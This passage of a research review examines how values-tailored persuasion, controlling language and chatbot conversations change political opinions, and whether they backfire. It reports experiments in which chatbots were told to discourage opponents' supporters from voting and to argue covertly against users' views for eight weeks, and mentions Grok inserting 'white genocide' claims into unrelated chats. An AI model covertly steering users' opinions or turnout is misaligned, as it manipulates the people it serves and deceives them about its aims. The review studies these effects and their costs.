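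Wrong guesses about a person's values do much less harm when the message doesn't conflict with those values. If only a third of wrong guesses produced a conflict and the rest had the same effect as a neutral message, the accuracy needed for a strongly liberal person would fall to about 66%.

*Green and Good?* (2024) tested mismatches closer to those in moral reframing. In its experiment, 715 American adults completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and then read a short statement about climate change. For five of the six groups, the statement continued with an argument based on one moral foundation. People who put little weight on care rated the care message as less effective than the statement alone, and people who put little weight on loyalty rated the loyalty message the same way. People who valued these foundations highly did not rate the matching messages reliably better than the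 statement alone.

Support for climate policy did not depend on whether the message matched the reader's values. Many participants already supported the policies, which may have hidden a benefit from matching, but support had plenty of room to fall. Readers may therefore dislike an argument that appeals to the wrong value without changing their view of the policy.

### Guessing values from party

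A persuader who knows only people's party affiliation might follow moral foundations theory and send conservatives a message about purity. In the climate experiments by Reinero and colleagues, two of which used politically balanced samples matched to the US census, messages based on wrong assumptions about people's top value did harm among moderates and conservatives. Moral reframing on climate usually aims to win over conservatives, so relying on the stereotype does harm among the people an advocate most needs to persuade.

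Most conservatives in those experiments put care first, as most liberals did, which also limits how much an accurate guess about someone's values can add. Suppose 60 of 100 conservatives put care first and 15 put purity first. A purity message sent to all of them would match 15 people, while a care message would match 60 without any data collection. Measuring each person's values would improve on the care message only for the other 40. If care is the most common top value, a good generic climate message may already match the top value of most of its readers.

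Party was also a poor guide in an experiment on universal basic income, a regular government payment to every adult. *The right message can shift support for universal basic income* (Dolan, 2026) describes how researchers measured 2,024 Americans' support for equality and for traditional family and social norms. Participants then read either a story about baseball or one of four short articles that linked basic income to one of these values. One article presented the payments as a way for households to return to living on a single income, and another presented them as money for drug users.

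People's reactions depended more on their own values than on their party. Republicans who valued equality became more favourable to basic income after reading that it would advance equality, but only a few participants were in this group. The experiment is therefore a reason to ask people about their values directly, but it is weak evidence of how much an equality argument would persuade such Republicans.

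### Charity appeals written for somebody else

Caffier and colleagues tested the effect of wrong guesses about an audience by showing people charity appeals written for someone unlike them. They created a false profile for each participant that reversed the person's age, gender, politics and religiosity. An older, right-leaning, religious man, for instance, would see appeals written for young, left-leaning women who were not religious. The profiles did not include measured values, but writers could draw on the values they associated with each audience.

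In both experiments, participants read six short posts for cancer charities. Humans wrote three of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other three, and each set had one personalised, one generic and one falsely personalised post. Participants could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalised posts raised no more than generic ones, while falsely personalised posts raised less. Among people who donated, the share of donations going to personalised posts was 3.8 percentage points larger than the share going to falsely personalised posts (confidence interval 0.3 to 7.3). In the second experiment, with 642 people, personalised posts raised more, receiving 13.7% of the available bonus money, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely personalised ones.

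Wrong guesses therefore reduced donations in only one of the experiments, and right guesses increased them in only one. By the break-even formula, no level of accuracy would have made personalisation worthwhile in the first experiment, but in the second it would have been worthwhile even if most guesses were wrong. A charity could not reliably set an accuracy target from results that differ this much.

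The penalty appeared more consistently in people's opinions of the posts, but only for posts written by GPT-4.5. In the second experiment, its falsely personalised posts scored 4.55 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 4.94 for its generic posts and 4.93 for its personalised ones. The falsely personalised posts also received fewer likes. False personalisation did not reliably change ratings of the human-written posts. Perhaps GPT-4.5 followed the profiles more closely than the human writers did, which would make a mismatch more obvious, but the experiments did not test this.

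Two features of the study probably exaggerated the penalty. Every detail in the false profiles was wrong, whereas a real database might have someone's age and gender right and only their religion wrong. Participants also saw all six posts on one page, so they could directly compare a post that seemed meant for somebody else with one that suited them.

Caffier and colleagues advise charities to use generic appeals when they doubt their data. That is sensible where a mistake would be easy to notice, but the donations in the second experiment give little reason to fear an occasional error.

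### Campaign appeals that reach the wrong voters

Political campaigns faced this problem long before chatbots. Hersh and Schaffner (2013), in *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity*, found that voters rarely preferred an appeal aimed at their own group to a general one. Voters who received an appeal meant for another group penalised the candidate enough to cancel the benefits of targeting.

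In one example from this research, reported in Yale Alumni Magazine's *Barack and Mitt, take note*, Latinos rated a fictional candidate about the same whether he promised to represent Latinos or to work for the middle class. Non-Latinos rated him 25 points lower out of 100 after the promise to Latinos. Eitan Hersh estimated that a quarter of the people campaigns target as Latino do not identify that way. His own entry in a campaign database listed him as an unmarried Protestant, though he is married and Jewish.

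With these figures, sending the Latino appeal to everyone on such a list would lose Williams about 6 points on average. The appeal would have to gain more than 8 points among the three-quarters whom the list identifies correctly to break even. The real loss might be smaller, because people wrongly listed as Latino may have a Latino spouse or parent and mind the appeal less than other voters.

Targeting can work when voters have reason to doubt that a candidate is on their side. *When Pandering is Not Persuasive* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2011), an earlier version of the research, describes an experiment with 2,500 Americans during the 2010 congressional campaign. When the candidate, Williams, was presented as a Republican, born-again Christians were over 20 points more likely to support him if he promised to work for religious conservatives than if he promised to work for the middle class. They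 may have found the promise informative because not every Republican politician shares their priorities.

The study's coefficients imply a gain of about 23 points among born-again Christians and a loss of about 30 among everyone else. The message would therefore break even if about 57% of the people who received it were born-again Christians, well below the break-even figures for the non-profit adverts. A campaign using church membership lists could probably reach that share. But only about a third of the participants were born-again Christians, so the same message would do badly if sent to everyone.

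The penalty for arguing from the wrong value is probably smaller than these. When a candidate promises to work for Latinos, other voters learn something about whose interests the candidate will put first, and they may reasonably object. But a carbon tax is the same policy whether it is defended as protecting the purity of nature or as preventing harm, so a listener who doesn't care about purity has less reason to think the tax will benefit somebody else at their expense.

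### What changes in a conversation

Participants in all these experiments read a fixed text and could not reply to it. A chatbot can ask people what matters to them before choosing an argument, which should make its first guess about their values more accurate. It can also drop an argument that goes badly, which should reduce the harm from a wrong guess.

Suppose a chatbot used the conservative argument on a strongly liberal person, then changed course and recovered four-fifths of the loss. The loss would fall from 1.33 SD to about 0.27 SD, and the break-even accuracy from 85% to about 54%. The four-fifths figure is only an assumption, but the example shows that the ability to recover from mistakes could matter as much as the quality of the data.

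However, the chatbot needs the listener to object before it can correct itself, and some people who dislike an argument will instead reply politely or leave. It also has to use what it learns about the person, which the chatbot in the transgender-rights experiment often failed to do.

An AI that appealed to many values in the same conversation would not need to guess which ones a person holds, but combining openly political appeals this way is risky. For a strongly liberal person, the conservative advert for the non-profit did nearly six times as much harm as the liberal one did good.

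A safer approach is to start with a neutral argument and appeal to a value only after the person has mentioned it. Starting this way loses little persuasive effect, since the neutral advert did about as well as the matched one for most people in the non-profit experiment. The main drawback is that it takes longer, so a voter who replies only once or twice may leave before revealing their values.

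A wrong guess about someone's values is also more personal in conversation. Someone who receives a leaflet aimed at religious voters can assume that the whole street got one. If a chatbot tells an atheist that her faith must matter to her, she learns that it made an assumption about her in particular. An apology may repair the mistake, but it also confirms that the chatbot was choosing arguments to suit the person it thought she was. Asking her what worries her most would reveal less about the strategy and leave her free to bring up faith herself.

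Researchers could weigh these advantages and risks by giving chatbots a false profile of each listener. They would tell half of the chatbots to keep arguing from that profile, let the other half change their arguments, and compare both groups with a chatbot that used a neutral argument throughout. If the chatbots that could change their arguments were still less persuasive than the neutral one, a wrong guess would weaken persuasion even when quickly corrected.

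## When pressure to agree causes resistance or reversal

An argument that fits someone's values can still provoke reactance if it makes them feel they have no choice about the conclusion. Reactance makes people somewhat harder to persuade, but whether it often reverses their opinion is much less certain.

### How reactance works

The American psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory in his 1966 book *A Theory of Psychological Reactance*. It describes four steps:

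1. A person believes they are free to do or think something. A voter, for example, takes it for granted that she can make up her own mind about a carbon tax.
2. Something threatens that freedom. A campaigner tells her that she has to support the tax.
3. The threat puts her in an unpleasant state, reactance, which motivates her to get the freedom back.
4. She tries to restore it. The most direct way is to oppose the tax, but she can also ignore the campaigner, pick holes in the argument or stop trusting the campaign.

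Opposing the tax is the only one of these responses that would count as a reversal. Reactance should be stronger when the freedom matters more to the person and when the threat to it is greater. Someone who never thought a decision was hers to make should feel no reactance, which may be why few drivers resent a sign telling them which side of the road to use.

Early researchers inferred reactance from what people did afterwards, but in 2005 James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed a way to measure it directly. Participants read a message, rate how angry or irritated it made them, and write down what they thought while reading. Coders then count the thoughts that criticise the message. Dillard and Shen compared several models of reactance, including anger alone and negative thoughts alone. The best-fitting model treated anger and negative thoughts as intertwined parts of a single reaction,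 as when a reader thinks "who are you to tell me that?" and gets angry at the same time.

Experimenters usually provoke reactance with controlling language. In *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, Petrova (2026) lists its typical features: commands with "must" or "have to", absolute claims, exclamation marks and statements that the reader has no choice. Milder messages use words such as "could" and "consider".

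Values-tailored arguments can easily become controlling, because the chatbot is telling people what follows from their own values. It might write, "If you really care about your family, you have to support this tax. There is no other responsible choice!" An autonomy-supporting version could appeal to the same value by saying, "You said your family comes first. Some parents back the tax because they expect cleaner air for their children, though you may weigh that differently." The controlling version implies that a mother who disagrees doesn't care about her family, so it insults her as well as threatening her freedom.

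### What controlling language costs a persuader

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pools 146 effects from 33 studies that appeared between 2005 and 2024.

| Relationship | Number of effects | Average r |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling language and anger | 28 | .21 |
| Controlling language and negative thoughts | 25 | .17 |
| Controlling language and reactance (both measures) | 53 | .20 |
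| Gain or loss framing and reactance | 12 | −.02 |
| Anger and persuasion | 42 | −.23 |
| Negative thoughts and persuasion | 39 | −.18 |

An r of .20 equals about 0.41 SD, so wording clearly affects how people react. The effect on persuasion is probably much smaller, because controlling language makes only some readers angry and anger only partly determines what they conclude. Multiplying the correlations for the two steps gives an r of about −.05 through anger and −.03 through negative thoughts. Even if these added up, controlling language would reduce persuasion by about 0.16 SD, or 4 points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. A chat that would otherwise move opinion by 8 points would still move it by 4.

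This estimate is rough because experimenters randomise the wording but not the anger, and people who already disagree with a message will probably be angrier and less persuaded. Reactance may therefore reduce persuasion less than estimated. Controlling language could also reduce persuasion in other ways, for instance by making the writer seem less competent.

Petrova reports similar results from a meta-analysis by Ma, Ebesu and Dillard, which covers 35 studies of personal health messages with 10,658 participants. It also examines a step between wording and reactance, which is whether readers felt that the message threatened their freedom. Controlling language increased this feeling, and people who felt threatened reported more anger and negative thoughts. Reactance was associated with less agreement and weaker intentions to change, but this link was relatively weak. Results also varied widely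 between studies. Messages with more controlling features did not reliably provoke stronger reactions, so one controlling feature may do as much harm as several.

Milder wording has the best support of any remedy, since every comparison of controlling and mild messages also tests it. Describing what people gain by agreeing, instead of what they lose by refusing, made no difference to reactance. Ma, Ebesu and Dillard suggest using stories or positive framing, but these suggestions are not results of their analysis. Positive framing looks unpromising if it only means talking about gains.

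### The rise and decline of the backfire effect

These correlations show that angrier readers agreed less than calmer ones. That could be true even if every reader had moved towards the message, so showing reversal requires a control group.

Reports of reversal go back at least to 1944, when a study of American voters described "several boomerangs" among people who resented what they had read or heard. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) traces the idea from there through several theories of public opinion. Its best-known modern version, the "backfire effect", comes from *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010).

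In autumn 2005, Nyhan and Reifler had 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a news report about a speech in which President Bush defended the Iraq war. A randomly chosen group read a version that added a correction, which said an official investigation had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Among conservatives, 32% of those who read the report without the correction agreed that Iraq had such weapons just before the invasion, compared with 64% of those who read it with the correction. Among everyone else, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it.

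Only 33 of the students were conservatives, so four or five people could account for the doubling. The margin of error on a difference between such small groups is about 33 percentage points either way, as large as the difference. However, Nyhan and Reifler analyzed the full five-point answers from all 130 students and found a statistically significant reversal among conservatives.

One explanation of the result is that people who argue back against unwelcome information bring to mind reasons for their original view, and may end up with more of these reasons than before. This explanation does not refer to freedom.

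A second round in spring 2006, with 197 students, gave mixed results. A simpler version of the weapons article made conservatives less likely to believe the claim, the opposite of the earlier result. But a correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue backfired, with agreement rising from 36% to 67% among 60 conservatives. A correction of the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research reduced belief among moderates and conservatives but left belief about the same among liberals, the group expected to resist it. Whether the articles appeared under the name of the New York Times or Fox News made no detectable difference.

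Nyhan and Reifler suggest that the war may have mattered less to conservatives by 2006. Among those who still ranked Iraq as the country's most important problem, the correction had no clear effect, but there were only eight of them.

Political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on a much larger scale. Poynter (2016) describes an early version of their work, in which 8,100 people saw corrections of politicians' claims on 36 topics. Only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired, and it did not when worded more simply. If corrections had no effect, chance would produce about one significant reversal in 36 tests.

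The final version of the study covered 52 topics and more than 10,000 people, and found no reversals. *The backfire effect is elusive* (Mind Hacks, 2018) reports that corrections moved beliefs significantly towards the facts on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Political loyalty therefore weakened the response a little.

Other attempts to reproduce backfire effects have also failed. *Processing political misinformation* reports two experiments in which belief in false claims by Donald Trump stayed below its starting level after correction. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, failed to replicate an earlier finding that repeating a vaccine myth to correct it makes people believe it more.

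Intentions may be more prone to reversal than beliefs. Guess and Coppock cite an experiment in which correcting vaccine myths lowered the intention to vaccinate among people already averse to vaccines, and a later study by some of the same researchers that replicated the result. They also cite a study that found boomerang effects among Republicans who read certain messages about climate change.

Some apparent reversals may come from the way researchers measure them. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, drawing on an earlier literature review, notes that most studies that found a backfire effect relied on a single question, which makes the answers noisy, and that participants may guess the purpose of the experiment and answer accordingly.

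### Arguments against people's policy opinions

Accepting a correction is easier than changing one's mind about a policy. A conservative can concede that Iraq had no weapons stockpiles and still think the invasion was right. The experiments by Guess and Coppock are closer to persuasion by a chatbot because they measured opinions as well as factual beliefs. The table shows how people responded to information that went against their own side.

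| Issue and audience | Information they received | Comparison group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control, supporters | Evidence that gun laws fail | No information | Share wanting stricter laws fell 7 percentage points |
| Gun control, opponents | Evidence that gun laws work | No information | Share rose 2 points, possibly by chance |
| Higher minimum wage, supporters | Two videos against | One video from each side | Support fell 0.48 on a seven-point scale |
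| Higher minimum wage, opponents | Two videos in favour | One video from each side | Support rose 0.77 |
| Death penalty, supporters | Each report that it increases crime | One report from each side | Support fell 0.33 on a seven-point scale |
| Death penalty, opponents | Each report that it reduces crime | One report from each side | Support rose 0.07, possibly by chance |

The gun control experiment used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 people and took place within weeks of a mass shooting in Orlando, when feelings about guns were strong. Even so, supporters of gun control shifted their views towards the evidence against it. The researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, and a broader index of gun policy opinions barely changed.

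The death penalty experiment adapted a 1979 study in which students who read mixed evidence reported becoming more extreme in their views. The new version found no such effect. Reading two reports that the death penalty deters crime, rather than two that it does not, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates went in the direction of the information. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects some participant numbers and small estimates but leaves this conclusion unchanged.

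The strongest evidence in the other direction comes from a field experiment. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) surveyed Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, then offered a randomly chosen group money to spend a month following an automated account that retweeted politicians, commentators and organisations from the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but that change could be due to chance.

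This is a reversal in the strict sense, because the experiment had a control group. However, the tweets came from public figures, whose views tend to be more polarised than ordinary voters' (Los Angeles Times, 2018). Politicians probably write many such tweets to rouse their own supporters rather than to win over opponents. A Republican who reads them for a month may mainly learn how much the other side dislikes her party.

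The two kinds of evidence are compatible. A single argument or piece of evidence rarely reverses opinion, even on a heated subject, but a month of messages from political opponents may. Guess and Coppock suggest that reversal may be more likely where the two sides routinely insult each other. A values-tailored chatbot normally affirms what the listener cares about instead of insulting them.

### Moral reminders that backfire

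Reversal appears more common in research on moral reminders, which are messages that encourage helpful or honest behaviour by bringing morality to mind, such as a note on a tax form about the hospitals that taxes fund. Frohly and colleagues' meta-analysis of more than 400 studies found that the reminders worked on average, with an effect of 0.24 SD, but backfired significantly in 12% of the studies.

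Chance would not normally produce findings of statistically significant harm in about 48 of 400 studies. If reminders never had any effect and each study reported one result at the usual 5% threshold, about 10 of the 400 (2.5%) would show significant harm. Because reminders help on average, chance should produce even fewer. With 100 people in each group and a true benefit of 0.24 SD in every study, almost none would find significant harm.

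The most likely explanation is that some reminders make people behave worse. If the reminders' true effects followed a bell curve centered on 0.24 SD, and each study had 100 people per group, statistically significant harm in 12% of studies would imply that more than a quarter of reminders do at least slight harm.

The 12% would be less alarming if it counted every study that found harm on at least one of several outcomes. A study that measures five unrelated outcomes has about a 12% chance of finding statistically significant harm on at least one, even when the message has no effect. Journals may also be more likely to publish studies of campaigns that backfired than of campaigns that had no effect, which would raise the share further.

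Reminders about the consequences of people's choices worked particularly well, while reminders about injunctive norms, meaning what people ought to do, were more likely to backfire. Reactance theory would predict this, because being told what one ought to do can feel like pressure. A values-tailored argument that says what a loyal or caring person should think probably carries the same risk. An argument that explains how a policy would affect the people the listener cares about should be safer.

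### Chatbots arguing for the other candidate

Elections are a hard test of a chatbot's persuasiveness, because many voters identify strongly with a party and already know the candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments conducted before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with an AI randomly assigned to argue for one of the two leading candidates. Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

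| Election | Participants | Gap between the groups after the conversations (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Harris or Trump | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canada, Carney or Poilievre | 1,530 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Poland, Trzaskowski or Nawrocki | 2,118 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |

The gaps in Canada and Poland are for the standard chatbot, which could use facts and evidence. Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides, so the effect of a single chatbot is smaller.

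People who opposed the chatbot's candidate generally moved towards that candidate. In *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) report that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot. About a third of the overall US effect remained more than a month later.

In the experiment in Poland, telling the chatbot not to personalise its arguments reduced the gap by 1.6 points, but the interval ran from a 6.0-point reduction to a 2.9-point increase, so personalisation may have had no effect. Telling it not to use facts reduced the gap by 7.7 points in Poland and 5.9 in Canada. This fits the earlier evidence that chatbots persuade mainly through the information they supply.

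These chatbots were also less likely than most to provoke reactance. *Peer Review File* (2025), which contains the referees' reports on the study, quotes instructions to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based". A chatbot that hectored people might have done much worse. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so people who dislike the idea of arguing with a machine may not have taken part.

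The strict test for reversal needs a control group that talks about something neutral, which the three election experiments lacked. A smaller experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic drugs, had one. Among 99 strong opponents of the measure, those who talked to the persuasive chatbot ended 14.8 points more favourable than those in the control group (interval 6.0 to 23.7). Among 209 strong supporters, those who talked to it ended 5.6 points less favourable than those in the control group.

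The backfire theory predicts that people with extreme views will harden them, but on average these people moved towards the argument. However, the scale hides reversal among them, because someone who starts at 0 out of 100 cannot go any lower. If the chatbot had hardened the views of a few strong opponents, most of them would have appeared unchanged.

The US experiment's turnout result has the same problem. The chatbots had instructions to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting. Since most citizens value the right to vote, reactance theory suggests that some of these supporters would have become more determined to use it. Their stated likelihood of voting did not change detectably, but at least half had already put it at 100% and could not have raised it.

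### How to test whether some people moved away

An average shift towards an argument can hide a minority who moved away from it. A person's opinion reverses when τᵢ(m), the change that message m produces in person i, is below zero. Nobody can observe τᵢ(m) directly, because the same person cannot both receive the message and not receive it.

Before-and-after ratings do not solve this problem, because people's answers vary even when their opinions stay the same. Someone whose real view is about 60 might answer 64 at the start of a survey and 55 at the end. If the random error in each answer has a standard deviation of about 7 points, the difference between two answers will have a standard deviation of about 10.

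The table shows how this affects the results in three invented cases. In the first, nobody's opinion changes. In the second, a chatbot moves everyone 3 points towards its position. In the third, it moves nine in ten people 5 points towards its position and one in ten 15 points away.

| Result | Nobody changes | Everyone moves 3 points towards | One in ten moves 15 points away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change | 0 | 3 points | 3 points |
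| Ratings that fall at all | 50% | 38% | 37% |
| Ratings that fall by more than 20 points | 2.3% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| Standard deviation of the changes | 10 | 10 | 11.7 |

The average is the same whether or not a minority reversed. More than a third of ratings fall even when the chatbot has persuaded everyone, so counting the ratings that fell doesn't show whether there was a backlash either.

Large falls in agreement are more informative, provided there is a control group. If agreement falls by over 20 points in clearly more people after the chat than without it, as in the last column, the chat must have moved some of them away from the position it argued for.

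A wider spread of opinion changes is weaker evidence of reversal. In the minimum wage experiment by Guess and Coppock, opinions varied more among people who saw two particular videos, one from each side, than among those who saw neutral ones. Reversal would widen the spread, but so would videos that persuaded some people much more than others.

Regression to the mean can also look like backlash. In Canada, Carney supporters who had been 100% sure they would vote were on average 1.2 points less sure after talking to the pro-Carney chatbot, while those who started below 100% rose by 5.4 points. The fall probably came from random variation, not from the chatbot putting off Carney's keenest supporters. Someone at 100% can only stay there or fall, so any such variation lowers that group's average, and it tends to raise the average of those who start lower. Lin and colleagues give this explanation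 for similar falls in Poland.

The most convincing test is to identify in advance who is likely to react badly. Suppose researchers suspect that strong party loyalists will, and the loyalists turn out to be the one in ten in the last column. They measure loyalty before the conversation, randomly assign loyalists to the persuasive chat or a neutral one, and compare the two groups' averages. Even with only 30 loyalists in each group, the 15-point reversal would be well outside the margin of error of about 5 points.

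Choosing a subgroup after seeing the results makes a false positive likely. If a message has no effect and researchers check 20 unrelated subgroups, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant reversal. One of Lin and colleagues' referees raised this concern and also noted that some groups were small. In the published supplement, the shift among strong opponents of the ballot measure remains significant after adjustment for the number of tests.

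To avoid picking subgroups by hand, Guess and Coppock used a statistical model that estimates each person's response from all their measured characteristics together. The model estimated that 93% of people would respond positively to positive information, and none of the estimated reversals was clearly different from zero. According to the errata, the 93% depended on random settings in the software, and rerunning the analysis gives 98% to almost 100%. But the model can only detect reversal linked to something the survey measured, so it can't detect, for example, that people react badly because the messenger reminds them of a bossy relative.

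### When resistance is most likely

A strong political identity makes people harder to persuade, but it seldom pushes their opinion the other way by itself. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The conversation still helped correct the misconception when a message said the model was biased against their party, but it was 28% less effective. Identity probably does more harm when the persuader openly belongs to the other side, as the accounts in the Twitter experiment did.

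Of the possible causes of anger, controlling language has the clearest experimental support, but most of the evidence comes from written health messages. In a conversation, the pressure could build over several turns. A chatbot might make a reasonable point, then repeat it more insistently when the listener objects, until the listener cares more about winning the argument than about the policy. The experiments with polite chatbots do not show how often this would happen.

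Threatening someone's values adds to the risk of backlash even when the wording is gentle, as the experiment with political adverts for a fictional charity suggested. Combining such a threat with controlling language may be worse than either alone. A chatbot that tells a religious man he must put equality before his church threatens both his freedom to decide and something he holds sacred.

Reactance theory implies that an easy exit matters, but there is much less direct evidence for this. People who can close a chat may regain their freedom by leaving, without opposing anything. Some people who dropped out of the chatbot group in the transgender-rights experiment may have done this. If so, an experiment that measures only those who stay would underestimate resistance, though not necessarily reversal.

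People who cannot leave a conversation have fewer ways to respond to pressure. A tenant who needs her landlord's chatbot to report a leak cannot simply close it when it starts arguing for a new rent policy, so rejecting the policy may be her only way to push back.

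## How people react when they notice a chatbot trying to persuade them

A polite chatbot that applies no pressure may still meet resistance once people realise that it is trying to persuade them. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) explains how people learn about the goals and tactics of those who try to influence them, and how they use this knowledge to cope. Consumers use it to judge the seller as well as the product. A shopper who recognises a sales trick may still buy the kettle but think less of the shop, which is a backlash against the source.

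### What people do once they recognise a motive

According to *The influence of advertising on compulsive buying*, persuasion knowledge includes beliefs about what marketers want, which tactics they use, whether those tactics work and are fair, and how to respond to them. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* explains that when people detect a tactic, the message changes meaning for them, and they may resist it. For example, a chatbot might tell a mother that she clearly cares about her children's health, then mention that a carbon tax would clean up the air. She may take the first remark as kindness. If she later learns that a campaign group runs the chatbot, she will see it as a way to set up the argument for the tax.

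People do not necessarily resist a message when they recognise the motive behind it. Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024) explain in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* that people may stay open to a message if they think the persuader is helping them reach their own goals, but become sceptical if they think the persuader's goals come first. A smoker who has asked a chatbot for help quitting will probably not mind that it keeps arguing against cigarettes.

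The experiments by Gurney and colleagues suggest that people look for motives more readily in conversation. Some participants saw an online restaurant listing with no hygiene grade, while others heard or read a conversation, sometimes with the Google Assistant, that left the grade out. Those who got the information through conversation judged the restaurant more harshly and were more likely to remember that the grade was missing. A chatbot that leaves out the case against a policy might therefore arouse more suspicion than a leaflet that does the same. But a user who has never heard the objections won't notice that they are missing.

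People who notice one advertiser's tactics may come to believe that all advertising is untruthful. Similarly, a user who catches a chatbot promoting a policy might start to doubt its medical advice.

### When personalisation feels intrusive

When a chatbot visibly uses personal data, people can realize that it is trying to persuade them. Suppose a woman asks for a dinner recipe, and the chatbot brings up her son's asthma, which she mentioned months ago, and then a clean-air policy. She can see that it tailored the argument to her, which she could not have seen from a generic argument about air pollution.

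*The influence of advertising on compulsive buying* cites a study in which a moderate increase in wording that refers to the reader, such as "You know that…", made adverts more persuasive, while an extreme increase made them less so. *Recognition and Resistance as Dual Pathways in Self-Relevant Advertising* (2026) argues that the same personal cue can make one person feel recognised and another feel intruded on. People who felt recognised responded more favourably, even after the analysis accounted for their personality and the message they saw. However, people who already like an advert may be more inclined to say it recognises them.

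Learning that a message is tailored does not seem to put people off. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) ran three studies with 432 to 669 participants each. They showed people real political adverts from Facebook, some of which matched the reader's openness to experience, a personality trait. Half of the matched adverts came with a pop-up, which in its final version warned that the advert seemed to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and that this was probably microtargeting. People rated the matched adverts as more persuasive than the unmatched ones, and the pop-up made no meaningful difference. Each study had at least a 94% chance of detecting a 5% drop in the ratings.

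The pop-ups may have failed because they revealed so little. Most people already know that a political advert is trying to persuade them, and an advert that suits an open-minded reader reveals nothing private. Carrella and colleagues also measured how persuasive people found each advert, rather than what they thought about the issue afterwards. If a mother mentions her child's illness for another reason and a chatbot uses it to promote a policy, she could react much more strongly. She may see this as a breach of confidence, even where the law allows it.

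### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, where few users could have missed them. Velez and colleagues tested whether a subtler chatbot could change people's opinions in ordinary use, and whether users would notice.

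They built their own chatbot platform, emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and enrolled 4,423 people. For four weeks, participants got used to the chatbot by planning trips, checking political claims and doing similar tasks, and their trust in it rose slightly. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people):** for eight weeks, the chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
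- **Control (1,106 people):** the chatbot had no such instruction.
- **Open persuasion (632 people):** the chatbot had no such instruction for eight weeks, then a different chatbot openly argued against the user's view on basic income during the final survey.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it relates to everyday subjects such as work and money. They expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics news story and suggested conversation topics, which raised the share to 60% by the end. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

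| Outcome, compared with the control group | Covert, eight weeks | Open, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude moved towards the side argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Users thought the chatbot was trying to persuade them | +0.13 SD | +1.55 SD |
| Users thought the chatbot was biased | +0.12 SD | +1.28 SD |

The covert effect on attitudes is small, with a 95% confidence interval that just reaches zero at the lower end and extends to 0.069 SD. It is small partly because some people were not exposed to the persuasion. Among people who received at least one persuasive conversation because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068 SD, still about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

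Some of the effect may also have faded before the survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14 standard deviations. The third of users whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further.

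A more likely explanation is that a passing remark is a weak argument. The sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in a typical open one. The open chatbot had room to make a case and answer objections.

The open conversation also shows that people do not always resist persuasion when they notice it. Participants could plainly tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it still moved their attitudes about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert persuasion did. It might have moved them further if they had not noticed.

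#### What the covert chatbot cost its operator

Users in the covert group were less willing than the control group to recommend the platform to a friend or to keep using it, by 0.113 SD on each measure. Their willingness to keep using it was 0.14 points lower on the five-point scale, as if one person in seven had lowered their answer by one step.

These averages include people who never heard about basic income. If only those who received a persuasive conversation became less willing to continue, the drop among them would be about 0.22 SD. In SD units, average willingness to use the chatbot fell more than three times as much as average opinion rose. The two measure different things, so a company could not treat them as equivalent, but the comparison suggests that covert persuasion is a bad choice for a business that depends on returning customers.

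This evidence is weaker than the result for attitudes. The researchers registered the questions about the platform shortly before the final survey and treat the answers as exploratory. After adjustment for the number of questions, the results were only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). An index of all the platform ratings fell by 0.08 SD, with an interval that just included zero.

Measured trust and usage did not fall. The covert group sent about four fewer messages per person over the eight weeks, which could easily be chance. But the researchers paid everyone $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, so annoyed users had a reason to stay. Answers to the question about future use may reflect dissatisfaction that the payments hid, or mild irritation that would never have led anyone to leave.

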